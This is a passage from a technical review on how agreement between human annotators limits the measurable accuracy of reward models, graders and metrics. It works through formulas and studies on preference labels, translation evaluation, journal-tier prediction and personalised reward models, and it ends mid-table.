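The derivation assumes that the test labels and the agreement rate come from experts drawn at random from the same group, who judge the same kinds of pairs. Agreement can vary greatly with the kind of pair and the annotators' proficiency. For comparisons of short summaries of online posts, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports agreement ranging from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

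The experts must also judge independently. The researchers in that study agreed about 73% of the time on one set of pairs, but about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons. A ceiling estimated from agreement after discussion would be far too high for labels from people working alone.

Finally, the derivation assumes that the model's input doesn't identify who supplied each label. If it does, the model can learn that person's tastes, and the ceiling on accuracy is higher.

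The agreement rate is an estimate. If two experts agree on 73% of 300 pairs, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. A true agreement rate of 68% would allow a ceiling of 68% to 80%, and a rate of 78% would allow 78% to 87%, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 68% to 87%. A model's score also has a margin of error, so a model can score above its true ceiling by luck on a small test.

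### Graded scores

A similar limit applies when experts give scores, such as 1 to 9, instead of choosing between two outputs. We can think of each score as the average that all experts would give, plus one rater's personal deviation from it. A model can predict the average, but not the deviations of an unknown rater. If r is one rater's reliability (the intraclass correlation), the model's correlation with that rater's scores is:

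correlation with one rater = (correlation with the average view) × √r

Noise in one rater's scores multiplies the correlation by √r, where r is the correlation between two raters. A correlation can't be more than 1, so even a perfect model's correlation with one rater can't be more than √r. If r is 0.49, for example, the limit is 0.70. Two raters correlate at only 0.49 because both sets of scores contain noise, which multiplies the correlation by √r twice. The √kappa in the formula for preference pairs arises in the same way.

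When three psychiatrists rated mental health replies, the pooled reliability was 0.269 for one psychiatrist's scores and 0.525 for the average of all three. These figures limit the correlation between a model's predictions and the psychiatrists' scores to about 0.52 for one psychiatrist and 0.72 for the average.

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compared a model's predictions with people's ratings of how safe the places in a set of images seemed. A single rating had a reliability of 0.138, which limits the model's correlation with single ratings to 0.37, and the model reached 0.125. Averaging the ratings for each image raised the limit to 0.737 and the model's correlation to 0.262. The second correlation is about twice the first, but both are about a third of their limits, and noise in the ratings does not explain the remaining gap.

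Researchers who use agreement between two people as the limit will therefore set it too low. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) makes this point about essay-marking programs. Researchers usually compare these programs with the weighted kappa between two human markers, but a program often has to predict the average of both markers' scores, which is less noisy than either score alone. If the two markers' scores correlate at 0.6, their average has a reliability of 0.75, and a program's scores could correlate with that average at up to 0.87. Agreement between markers understates the limit more when the markers are noisier.

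### A related bound on human accuracy

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, instead assume that each item has a correct answer that nobody has observed, and ask whether a model gives that answer more often than the average annotator does.

The average annotator's accuracy can be no higher than the square root of the agreement rate, provided that one annotator being right makes it no less likely that another is. Two people who are both right must agree, so the agreement rate is at least the probability that both are right. Under that assumption, this probability is at least the product of their accuracies. If the two are equally accurate, the product is their accuracy squared, so their accuracy is at most the square root of the agreement rate.

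This limit is closely related to the ceiling for reward models. If the correct answer is whatever most experts prefer, an expert is right on a given pair with probability ½ + d, so the average expert's accuracy equals the ceiling. At agreement rates of 65%, 73% and 80%, the square-root rule from Xu and colleagues limits the average expert's accuracy to 80.6%, 85.4% and 89.4%. The formula for preference pairs gives slightly lower limits of 77.4%, 83.9% and 88.7%, because it includes cases where two experts agree on the wrong answer. The advantage of the square-root rule is that it works with any number of options.

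Xu and colleagues use the model's agreement with the human labels as a lower limit on its true accuracy. This requires that, when a human label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. If the model's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, they conclude that the model is better than the average annotator.

They checked these assumptions on 100 images of coloured shapes, where the correct answer was the most common colour or shape. Ten annotators averaged 83.6% accuracy for colour and 54.2% for shape, and both assumptions held. The researchers then applied the method to existing language tests. On 10,000 questions about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the upper limit on the annotators' accuracy was 87.9% and the best model scored 91.9%, so the researchers could be more than 99.9% confident that the model was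 better than the annotators. On 1,821 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, a model scored 97.1% against a limit of 93.9%, but they could be at most 62% confident because the sample was smaller.

The method is harder to apply to expert preferences. Its assumption about the model fails if the model has learned the annotators' shared mistakes, such as favouring long answers. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some correct answers to check the assumption, which isn't possible when no correct answer exists.

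### What early reward models achieved

Three early studies from OpenAI and Anthropic reported both annotator agreement and reward model accuracy. Their annotators were contractors and crowd workers rather than specialists, but the same calculations apply.

Stiennon and colleagues, who provide the most detail, used pairs of summaries written by the same language model, so the reward model could not score well just by identifying the better system. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on judgements from four groups at a time, and tested them on judgements from both those annotators and the group left out.

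| Study and test labels | Agreement between two annotators | Possible ceiling | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues: posts summarised by a small model | 68.6% | 68.6–80.5% | 70.8% |
| Same study: posts summarised by a larger model | 70.8% | 70.8–82.2% | 69.7% |
| Same study: posts summarised by a model trained on human feedback | 60.4% | 60.4–72.8% | 62.3% |
| Same study: news articles | 66.9% | 66.9–79.1% | 66.5% |
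| Ouyang and colleagues: annotators seen in training | 72.6% | 72.6–83.6% | 72.4% |
| Same study: annotators not seen in training | 72.6% | 72.6–83.6% | 69.6% |

In most rows, the reward model matched an annotator about as often as another annotator did. Stiennon and colleagues fairly describe their model as approaching the accuracy of a single human. The model may still have had more to learn, because the highest possible accuracy is at least the agreement rate and could be higher.

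Their own data suggest the ceiling was higher. On the four kinds of pairs in the table, the combined verdict of several annotators matched another annotator's label 74.4%, 73.1%, 66.0% and 74.5% of the time. The combined verdict contains no information about who supplied that other label, so it can't systematically beat the ceiling. These figures are therefore lower limits on the ceiling, and all of them are above the reward model's accuracy. The standard errors are two to eight percentage points, so the first row is the most informative. It puts the ceiling between about 74% and 80%, compared with the model's accuracy of 70.8%.

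Another result supports this. In the training data, one annotator matched a researcher 72% of the time, while the majority of three annotators did so 77% of the time. If people were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, taking a majority would not have helped. Both figures are consistent with people splitting evenly on about 19% of pairs and 87 to 13 on the others, which would put the ceiling at about 80%. This estimate assumes that researchers judge summaries much as the annotators do. The study also gives no margin of error for the five-point gain.

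The reward model also agreed more often with the combined verdicts than with single labels, as the calculations for majority labels predict. On news articles, its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 80.0%, although the 80.0% has a standard error of six percentage points.

In the InstructGPT experiment, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 2.8 points, to 69.6%, on annotators it had not learned from, so most of what it had learned applied to other people too. If agreement on the test pairs was also 72.6%, that accuracy was at least three points below the ceiling and possibly as much as 14. A separate group of annotators, who supplied no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. This figure is not comparable with the 69.6%, because the groups left out of the reward model experiment came from the original annotators.

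These margins of error may also be too small. Annotators for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine responses at once, and a ranking of nine responses produces 36 pairs. One unusual ranking can affect many of those pairs, so 300 pairs from a few rankings give a less precise estimate than 300 separate comparisons.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic researchers agreed with crowd workers about 63% of the time, while a reward model trained on the crowd workers' choices reached 74%, 70% and 67% accuracy on three test sets. The first set contained replies from an early chatbot, and the other two contained replies from improved versions, which were harder to tell apart.

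The 63% is the agreement rate between researchers and crowd workers, so it sets no useful upper limit on the reward model's accuracy. Suppose 90% of crowd workers favour one reply in every pair, and 66% of researchers favour the same one. A researcher and a crowd worker would agree about 63% of the time, yet a model could match the crowd workers 90% of the time. If 63% were instead the agreement rate between two crowd workers, the limit would be at most 75.5%, and a score of 74% would be close to the highest possible. To find the limit, Bai and colleagues would have needed two or more crowd workers to judge the same pairs.

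## Can a reward model judge better than individual experts?

A model can agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other, although researchers often assume it can't. The formula for the accuracy ceiling shows that this is possible, and some models have done it. But a model that predicts an expert's labels better than another expert does is not always a better judge.

### An assumption without a source

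Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of this assumption in research on language processing. They quote six papers that state it without citing evidence, and a professional literature search service couldn't find a source either. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) takes as its main hypothesis the softer claim that agreement approximates an upper bound on performance. Its classifiers came close to the annotators' agreement on three datasets and fell short on three others, which fits the hypothesis but doesn't rule out that a better classifier could exceed that agreement. *SemClinBr* quotes Roberts and colleagues, who reject the idea of a limit and treat agreement as a sign of how hard a task is.

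Boguslav and Cohen also collected counterexamples. The search service examined about 100 papers and found six in which a system scored higher than the annotators' agreement. The six papers covered 20 systems, for tasks such as finding heart attacks in health records and detecting lies in court testimony. The median agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.84.

The search selected papers because they contained a counterexample, so it can't show how common counterexamples are. The systems that did not beat agreement had a median score of 0.59, compared with a median agreement of 0.76. Many comparisons also compare kappa with F1, a score that combines missed items and false alarms. The two are equivalent when chance agreement is close to zero, as when annotators mark phrases in a long text, but not in general.

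Boguslav and Cohen argue that the 20 results are not just noise, because systems scored higher where annotators agreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The selection alone produces part of this pattern. If we draw pairs of random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep only those in which the second is larger, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.5. The lie detector differs because whether a witness lied does not depend on what annotators think, so a system can predict it well even if annotators barely agree.

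### Simulated annotators

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested whether agreement between annotators limits how well a model can perform, using simulated annotators whose labelling rules they knew exactly. In the first experiment, each item had one feature, x, drawn from a bell curve. An annotator labelled it positive with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), so an item with x = 1 got a positive label 73% of the time.

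Two simulated annotators followed this rule independently. Each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. Richie and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on the pooled training labels and repeated the simulation 100 times. The average kappa was 0.16 between the two annotators and 0.35 between the model and an annotator.

The ceiling explains the size of this gap. With these probabilities, two annotators should agree on about 59% of items, and a model that always gives the more likely label should match an annotator on about 67.5%. That accuracy corresponds to a kappa of 0.35, so the model had learned nearly all it could.

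The second experiment varied four conditions:

| Condition | Values tested | Effect on the model's lead over agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the annotators' thresholds | None, or 0.25 or 0.5 either side of the middle | A bigger difference increased it |
| Consistency of each annotator | Three levels, the highest giving kappas of about 0.6 to 0.7 | The model still led in most settings |
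| Influence of a second feature that the model could not see | Weight of 0, 0.25 or 0.5, compared with 1 for x | More influence reduced it |
| Random noise in the model's own verdicts | Absent or present | Noise generally reduced it |

Richie and colleagues ran each of the 54 combinations 400 times. On average, the model beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of them, including 26 of the 27 in which its verdicts had no noise. The exception among those 27 combined identical, highly consistent annotators with the strongest hidden feature. The model also came out ahead in the combination that the researchers consider realistic, which had a kappa of 0.61 between annotators, slightly different thresholds and a weak hidden feature.

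The agreement rate between annotators was easier to beat when they used different rules, because a model trained on all their labels can learn a compromise. Suppose two annotators never make random errors, but one labels an item positive when x is above 0.5 and the other when it is above −0.5. They disagree on the 38% of items in between, so their agreement rate is 62%. A model trained on both sets of labels learns a threshold near 0 and matches each annotator on 81% of items.

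If both annotators had used a threshold of 0, they and the model would have agreed on everything. The difference in their rules lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to 81% and the annotators' agreement from 100% to 62%. The model's accuracy was higher than the annotators' agreement because the model had learned a compromise between their rules, but nothing in the simulation makes that compromise more correct than either rule.

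### Which errors cancel out?

A model gains a more meaningful advantage when experts' errors are random, because random errors largely cancel out in training. Suppose each expert picks the better of two proposals 75% of the time, and the errors have nothing to do with the text. Two experts would then agree on 62.5% of pairs. A model trained on thousands of their labels could learn to pick the better proposal every time, and would then match an expert's label on 75% of pairs.

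Errors that experts share do not cancel out. Suppose that in a fifth of pairs the worse proposal is longer, and its length misleads 75% of experts. The model learns to prefer the longer proposal in those pairs. Two experts still agree on 62.5% of all pairs, and the model still matches 75% of their labels, but it now picks the better proposal in 80% of pairs instead of 100%. Test labels from the same experts can't reveal this fault, because the model's measured accuracy is the same with or without it.

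Even so, this model is right more often than the average expert, who picks the better proposal in 65% of pairs. But the model is never right on the misleading pairs, while a single expert is right on them a quarter of the time. A developer who replaced a varied panel with the model would lose the minority of experts who judge those pairs correctly.

### Editors, junior researchers and models

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) compared models directly with journal editors. They chose 120 management papers published after June 2025 and had a language model turn each into a research pitch of 120 to 150 words. Each pitch gave the research question, its background and the paper's claimed contribution, but not the results, authors or journal.

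Management specialists on the team sorted 19 journals into four tiers, called exceptional, strong, fair and limited. Each pitch received the tier of the journal that had published its paper. There were 30 pitches per tier, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members rated eight pitches each, which gave about three ratings per pitch. A second panel of 174 junior researchers, mostly doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, together supplied about 21 ratings per pitch. Gong and colleagues also tested 11 leading general-purpose models from March 2026, giving them written criteria for novelty and usefulness.

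Finally, the researchers fine-tuned four models on 4,479 other management pitches, each labelled with its journal's tier. Before fine-tuning, the three smaller models scored between 22.5% and 26.7%.

| Judge | Accuracy | Pitches |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, average of 11 | 31.1% | 120 |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% | 120 |
| Editors, individually | 36.2% | 120 |
| Best general-purpose model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% | 120 |
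| Model trained by reinforcement learning to reason first | 40.3% | 120 |
| Junior researchers, majority verdict | 40.8% | 103 |
| Editors, majority verdict | 41.6% | 89 |
| Four fine-tuned models | 55.0–59.2% | 120 |

The majority verdicts leave out pitches with tied votes, but this doesn't explain the models' lead. On the 89 pitches with a clear majority among editors, a combination of two fine-tuned models scored 62.9%, against 41.6% for the editors.

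Three ratings per pitch are not many, especially when the editors agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.047). More ratings would probably have helped, but not enough to match the models. Junior panels of the same size as the editors' averaged 36.1%, and the full junior panel, with about seven times as many ratings per pitch, reached only 40.8%.

The general-purpose models tended to rate pitches leniently or avoid firm judgements. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of pitches in a single tier. GPT-5.5 scored 27.1% with extended reasoning when Gong and colleagues tested it in May 2026. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures may not describe what a general-purpose model can do now.

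#### Confidence

A fine-tuned model assigns a probability to each of the four tiers, and the highest probability serves as its confidence. Gong and colleagues report how accurate three of the management models were on the pitches they were most confident about. On each model's 12 most confident pitches, two models were right every time and the third was right on 11. On each model's most confident 30, accuracy fell to between 73% and 80%. The researchers also trained separate models for seven other social sciences. Across all eight fields, accuracy on the most confident tenth of pitches averaged 94.6%.

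The editors' confidence was much less useful. On a scale from 1 to 5, it averaged 3.58 when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A developer could therefore let a model handle the clearest cases and send the rest to people, as Gong and colleagues propose. The developer would first need to check the model's probabilities, because the confidence of Qwen3-4B, the most accurate management model, differed from its accuracy by 36 percentage points on average. Its confidence is more useful for ranking its predictions than for estimating how often they are right.

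Agreement between models may also indicate that a judgement is right. All four management models agreed on 51 pitches and were right about 36 of them, or 71%. Gong and colleagues highlight that the models were right about all 14 of these pitches that came from exceptional journals. But some of the 15 errors may have been pitches from lower tiers that all four models called exceptional, so a unanimous verdict of "exceptional" is not necessarily right.

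#### Direct training and reasoning

The model trained by reinforcement learning wrote out its reasoning before choosing a tier. It earned 1 point for the right tier, 0.3 for a neighbouring tier and nothing for a more distant one. It also earned nothing if its reasoning pointed to a different tier from its final answer. It scored 40.3%, at least 14 percentage points below every model trained directly on the labels.

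Gong and colleagues suggest that this kind of judgement is tacit, so examples teach it better than explicit reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the reward gives 0.3 credit for a near miss, while the test gives none. Suppose a model thinks a pitch has a 40% chance of being exceptional, 30% of being strong and 30% of being fair. "Exceptional" is the answer most likely to be right, but its expected reward is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.49, compared with 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.51 for "strong". The reward therefore favours cautious answers near the middle.

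Direct training beat this particular reinforcement learning method, but the comparison does not show that reasoning harms judgement in general. Some separate evidence suggests that reasoning does not help with this task. Over 1,520 pitches from all eight fields, GPT-5.5 scored 31.2% with extended reasoning and 32.3% without it. But both scores are so low that there was little judgement for reasoning to improve.

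### Predicting the verdict or judging the idea?

The fine-tuned models predicted a journal's tier clearly better than the editors did. This doesn't show that they were better judges of research, because the test favoured them in several ways.

The editors' task was to rate the quality of the research idea as "Top", "Top−", "Good" or "Fair", not to predict the journal. An editor who thought that a top journal had published a dull idea was supposed to rate it low, but the test counted that rating as an error. The models had been trained on the journal tiers themselves.

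The models could also learn the boundaries between tiers from thousands of examples. The editors seem to have agreed more about the order of the pitches than about these boundaries. Their agreement was 0.047 by kappa, which counts every mismatch equally, but 0.307 by Krippendorff's alpha, which treats neighbouring tiers as closer than distant ones.

A pairwise test suggests that general-purpose models can rank pitches fairly well but have great difficulty placing the boundaries between journal tiers. Gong and colleagues asked models to choose between two pitches at a time. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 picked the one from the higher-tier journal in 84.3% of 300 pairs. The same model scored 76.0% before fine-tuning, and GPT-5.2 scored 78.7%, although it had named the right tier for only 31% of pitches.

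The fine-tuned model's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 24 points on the four-tier test to less than six on the pairwise test. The editors didn't take the pairwise test, so we can't tell how much the model's lead over them would have shrunk.

Another advantage for the models is that a pitch can contain clues to its journal that have little to do with merit. *Leadership Quarterly* is one of the five journals in the "fair" tier, so a model could learn that pitches about leadership often belong there. Study designs could provide similar clues. Gong and colleagues write that they removed the methods, but the instructions for producing the pitches asked for the study's approach, and one sample pitch describes a two-by-two experiment on how recruiters view applicants who list video gaming on their résumés.

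Gong and colleagues doubt that the models relied on surface clues, because the same models scored close to chance before fine-tuning. But fine-tuning could teach the models to link topics with tiers. A stronger test would compare pitches on the same narrow topic from journals in different tiers.

Editors, meanwhile, had less information than they normally use. They usually decide on a complete paper, based partly on how well the authors carried out the study, which they can't judge without the methods and results. A model can still learn which kinds of pitch tend to end up in which journals.

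The pattern of errors also suggests that the models and editors used largely different information, and that the models were not simply applying the editors' shared judgement more consistently. The editors' majority was right on 43% of the pitches that the two combined models got right, and on 39% of those that the models got wrong. If both had relied on the same signs of quality, the editors should have done noticeably better on the first group. This is weak evidence, because there were only 89 pitches.

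Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a journal's tier is only a proxy for merit, since a strong idea can appear in a minor journal because of poor execution, and reviewers and editors add further noise. They argue that the comparison between models and people is still fair because this noise affects every judge equally.

That is true of random noise, but not of a tier's consistent preference for certain topics. That preference helps a model that has learned it but not an editor who ignores it. Gong and colleagues accept that their models may inherit such biases, including a preference for incremental over novel work.

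A broader argument is that a model trained on journals' publication records could judge papers better than an editor. Individual reviewers are unreliable, but a journal's reputation reflects thousands of decisions over decades, so it may contain collective knowledge that no single editor can express. This is plausible, since random errors can cancel out over many decisions. But publication records also contain shared biases, and accuracy at predicting journal tiers doesn't show how much of each the model has learned.

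A more direct test would have a large panel of editors independently compare full proposals in pairs. Researchers could then check whether the model predicted the panel's majority more often than a single editor from outside the panel did. If it did, the model would be better than an individual editor at representing the profession's view. To show that it was better at finding good research, researchers would need evidence that doesn't come from editors, such as whether the findings held up.

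### Translation

Translation offers a closer match between what models predict and what people judge. Automatic metrics such as COMET and MetricX are language models fine-tuned on human ratings of translations, which makes them reward models, though they are called metrics. Researchers test them by comparing their scores with new human ratings.

Automatic translation metrics overtook non-expert raters some years ago. When professional translators re-rated systems from a 2020 translation competition by marking individual errors, most automatic metrics matched their rankings better than the competition's original human scores did.

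*Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) ranks human annotators and automatic metrics together by how well each agrees with human reference ratings. The best metrics often rank level with the human annotators or above them. This suggests that a metric can predict one person's ratings as well as another person can, but Proietti and colleagues urge caution about calling this human parity.

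One reason for caution is that the reference ratings may contain errors. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) asked professional translators to review error annotations that they, another translator or an automatic system had made on a translation. In all three cases, there was evidence that the review improved the annotations. A metric that matches a translator's first attempt therefore may not match the translator's careful judgement, and some of the errors counted against a metric may be mistakes in the reference.

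The translators produced better annotations when they started from the automatic system's marks than when they started from nothing, with no extra human work. The marks were useful to them as a first draft whether or not the system was the better judge. The experiment used only news articles and two reasonably good automatic systems, so a weaker system might not help.

In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude that progress depends on both better rating methods and high-quality annotations by skilled linguists. As metrics come to agree with ordinary annotations almost as well as those annotations agree with each other, researchers need more careful labels to tell whether the metrics are still improving.

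Models may not need special training to match the level of agreement between human annotators. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) tested general language models on two common schemes for marking translation errors. On some tasks, the models' agreement with human annotators was indistinguishable from the annotators' agreement with each other. As with the early reward models, matching this rate doesn't show how much better a model could do.

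### Professional work

The automatic grader for OpenAI's GDPval shows that a capable model can also agree with experts less often than experts agree with each other. GDPval, released in 2025, tests AI systems on realistic tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal document or a financial analysis. Experts from each occupation compare the results with another professional's work without knowing which is which.

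OpenAI built GDPval's grader to predict experts' verdicts. It agreed with the experts about 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other about 71% of the time. If each verdict were a choice between two options, the highest agreement any grader could reach with individual experts would be between 71% and 82%, so this grader could improve by 5 to 16 percentage points. GDPval also allows ties, so this range is approximate.

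## Does it help to model each expert separately?

The ceilings described so far apply to a pooled model, which predicts the same choice for every expert on a given pair. A model that is also given the expert's identity can score higher, because an expert with firm views is predictable even on pairs where the profession is evenly divided.

### How knowing the judge changes the limit

Suppose two physicists judge the same 100 pairs of proposals, and each pair contains an ambitious proposal and a safe one. The first physicist always chooses the ambitious proposal and the second always chooses the safe one. A pooled model makes the same prediction for both physicists, so it matches exactly one of them on each pair and scores 50%. A model that is also given the judge's identity can match all 200 verdicts.

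Now suppose that each physicist marks the wrong proposal by mistake on 10% of pairs. The pooled model still scores 50%, and the informed model can score 90%. The informed model is limited by how consistent each expert is. The earlier formula for the ceiling still works if we replace agreement between experts with each expert's agreement with themselves. If asked twice, each physicist would give the same verdict on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²), so the formula puts the ceiling between 82% and 90%. The true ceiling is 90% because mistakes are equally likely on every pair.

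Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) show in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that giving a reward model the expert's identity never lowers its highest possible accuracy, and raises it only when experts usually prefer different options. Suppose three experts choose Proposal B over Proposal A 90%, 90% and 30% of the time. A pooled model, which isn't given the expert's identity, does best by always picking B, which matches 70% of verdicts. A model given the expert's identity can pick A for the third expert and match 83%. If the third expert chose B 60% of the time instead, both models would do best by always picking B, so identifying the expert would not improve accuracy.

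Modelling each expert separately can raise the best performance a reward model could reach, but it doesn't guarantee a better model. Each expert supplies only a small part of the data, and Barreto and colleagues' analysis implies that when experts agree, a model that distinguishes between them may need more examples to perform as well as one that doesn't.

### Separating stable opinions from slips

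Before modelling individuals, a developer needs to know how much of the disagreement is stable. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, estimate this from items that the same person labelled more than once. They define a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they labelled the item many times, attentively and without remembering earlier answers. If a label differs from the primary label with probability f, two labels from the same person differ when exactly one of them is a slip:

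share of repeats that differ = 2f(1 − f)

f = (1 − √(1 − 2 × share of repeats that differ)) / 2

The method has three steps:

1. Group items by how evenly annotators split on them, and estimate f for each group from the repeated labels.
2. Correct the split on each item. With two possible labels, the corrected share is (observed share − f) / (1 − 2f).
3. Draw at least ten labels per item from the corrected split, and test the model against all of them.

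Gordon and colleagues corrected for annotators' inconsistency in Jigsaw, a set of 1.8 million online comments that annotators had marked as toxic or not. In one group of disputed comments, annotators who labelled the same comment twice gave different labels 29.1% of the time, so f, the chance that a label departs from the annotator's usual judgement, is about 0.18. If six of ten annotators call such a comment toxic, the corrected share is about 65%.

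This usually lowers a model's reported score, because developers normally test against the majority label. A model that always predicts the majority label scores 100% on that test, but much less when the test counts each person's opinion separately:

| Task | Accuracy against all the original labels | Accuracy against estimated primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether articles are credible | 49.1% | 62.6% |
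| Rating adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Choosing the meaning of a word | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The last column gives the estimated highest score a pooled model could reach if judges made no slips. On article credibility, the remaining 37 percentage points are stable disagreement, which only a model that takes account of who is judging could predict. On word meanings, such a model could gain almost nothing.

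Gordon and colleagues measured how often a model ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one. A model with a popular design scored 0.973 against majority labels but 0.726 against primary labels. Always predicting the majority label would have scored 0.734, so the model had almost no room to improve without knowing who was judging.

The estimates are rough. Only the toxicity and adult-content datasets had repeated labels. For the others, the researchers predicted each annotator's labels from those of similar annotators and treated any label that differed from the prediction as a slip, so a firm opinion that nobody else shares would count as noise. When they checked the method on 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, it moved measured accuracy only 27% of the way from the figure based on single labels to the figure based on people's usual answers. The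 repeated labels also came from crowd workers, so they don't show how consistent experts are.

### Predicting each member of a panel

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) predict how each annotator would rate a new item. They used 107,620 online comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. The 17,280 annotators had each rated at least 20 comments. Their model combines separate numerical representations of the comment, the annotator and the annotator's groups, such as gender and political affiliation.

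To judge a new comment, a developer describes a panel, such as six conservatives and six liberals. The program draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many panels and returns the median of the averages.

On comments held out from training, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a pooled model. A version given only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81, so group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement. If the same is true of experts, a doctor's age or specialty would be a poor substitute for that doctor's own verdicts.

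Some of the improvement may come just from learning how strict each person is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which one fixed adjustment per annotator made predictions of toxicity ratings far more accurate. Similarly, interviews with the three psychiatrists revealed different clinical outlooks, but a model could predict 92% of Psychiatrist C's boundaries scores by always answering 2. Strictness cancels out when an expert compares two outputs, so modelling individuals may help less with preference pairs than with ratings.

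### Shared features, personal weights

Barreto and colleagues offer a simpler design for preference pairs. An ordinary reward model multiplies the numbers that represent an output by one set of weights. Theirs gives each person a separate set:

score for person h = w₁(h) × φ₁ + w₂(h) × φ₂ + …

The features φ₁, φ₂ and so on describe the output and are the same for everyone. The weights show how much person h likes or dislikes each feature. Suppose two features happen to track boldness and feasibility, and Proposal A has values of 1 and 2 on them while Proposal B has 2 and 0. An expert with weights of 1 and 0.2 scores A at 1.4 and B at 2.0. An expert with weights of 0.3 and 1 scores A at 2.3 and B at 0.6. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a 65% chance that the first expert prefers B and a 15% chance that the second does.

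The developer first trains the features and the weights together on many people's comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss. To add a new person, the developer keeps the features fixed and finds the weights that best predict that person's choices, so the person doesn't have to explain their taste. Fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the features of the two outputs in each comparison, so it is quick and can't get stuck on a poor solution.

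Barreto and colleagues tested the design on 500 simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new person, the model predicted about 70% of that person's other choices. Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance with the same ten examples in their prompts.

Fitting separate weights for each person to the features of a model trained on everyone's pooled judgements brought almost no benefit. For such weights to help, the features have to come from training that distinguishes between people, which is another reason to store an annotator identifier with every judgement.

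The simulated people suited the method unusually well, because their preferences were weighted sums, as the method assumes. In a more realistic test, existing reward models were used in place of people, and the method matched or beat a pooled model in most cases. But the test included only pairs on which at least three of the eight or ten reward models disagreed with the majority, which favours a personal model.

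Barreto and colleagues also analysed how to divide a fixed number of comparisons between people. If m people each judge n pairs, the variance of the model's measured loss is:

(variance within a person / n + variance between people) / m

If the variance is 1 within a person and 0.25 between people, 1,000 comparisons estimate the average preference with a variance of 0.026 when ten experts judge 100 pairs each, and 0.0035 when 100 experts judge ten pairs each. More judgements from the same few people cannot remove the uncertainty about everyone else. However, learning personal weights requires several comparisons from each expert, so one pair each would be too few.

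### Tests on researchers

Two studies from late 2026 tested personal models on researchers' opinions of research ideas. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited seven researchers in quantum algorithms. Each compared 25 pairs of proposals, 15 for fitting the model and 10 for testing it.

In this method, a language model scores every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. A population model weights the differences between two proposals' scores to predict which one is better. During training, a teacher model improves the scoring instructions and general rules using "privileged hindsight", which is information about what happened later, such as results and citations. The finished system receives only what was known when the proposal was written. It then adjusts the weights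 for each researcher and adds personal rules if they improve predictions on that researcher's 15 comparisons.

The accuracy measure counts a pair as correct only if the prediction is right in both orders, and gives more weight to choices the researcher was confident about. The population model scored 68.0%. Adjusting the weights gave 67.9%, and adding personal rules gave 69.3%. The full gain of 1.3 percentage points is equivalent to about one extra correct pair out of the 70 tested, which could easily be luck.

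Fan and colleagues also compared their system with eight other ways of personalising predictions, which scored between 41.9% and 64.2%. The population model alone beat all eight without using any of the researcher's comparisons, so the system's advantage over them comes mainly from the shared criteria and general weights. Despite its name, the population model was trained on labels from three AI judges, not on a survey of researchers.

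The clearest sign of individual taste comes from two researchers who judged the same ten test pairs and made opposite choices on five. Like any pooled model, the population model predicts the same choice for both researchers, so it got exactly five of the ten verdicts on those pairs right. The personal models got eight right. On the five pairs where the researchers agreed, both kinds of model got six of the ten verdicts right. Switching to personal models raised one researcher's score from four to eight out of ten and lowered the other's from seven to six. That is a net gain of three correct predictions, so the other five researchers probably gained nothing or lost slightly.

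The second study, TIGER, had far more data per person, with 2,000 rated ideas from each of two PhD students. Gu and colleagues trained on the ideas for 320 research requests and tested on those for another 80.

| Source of the reward model's training ratings | Accuracy on PhD student 1 | Accuracy on PhD student 2 |
|---|---|---|
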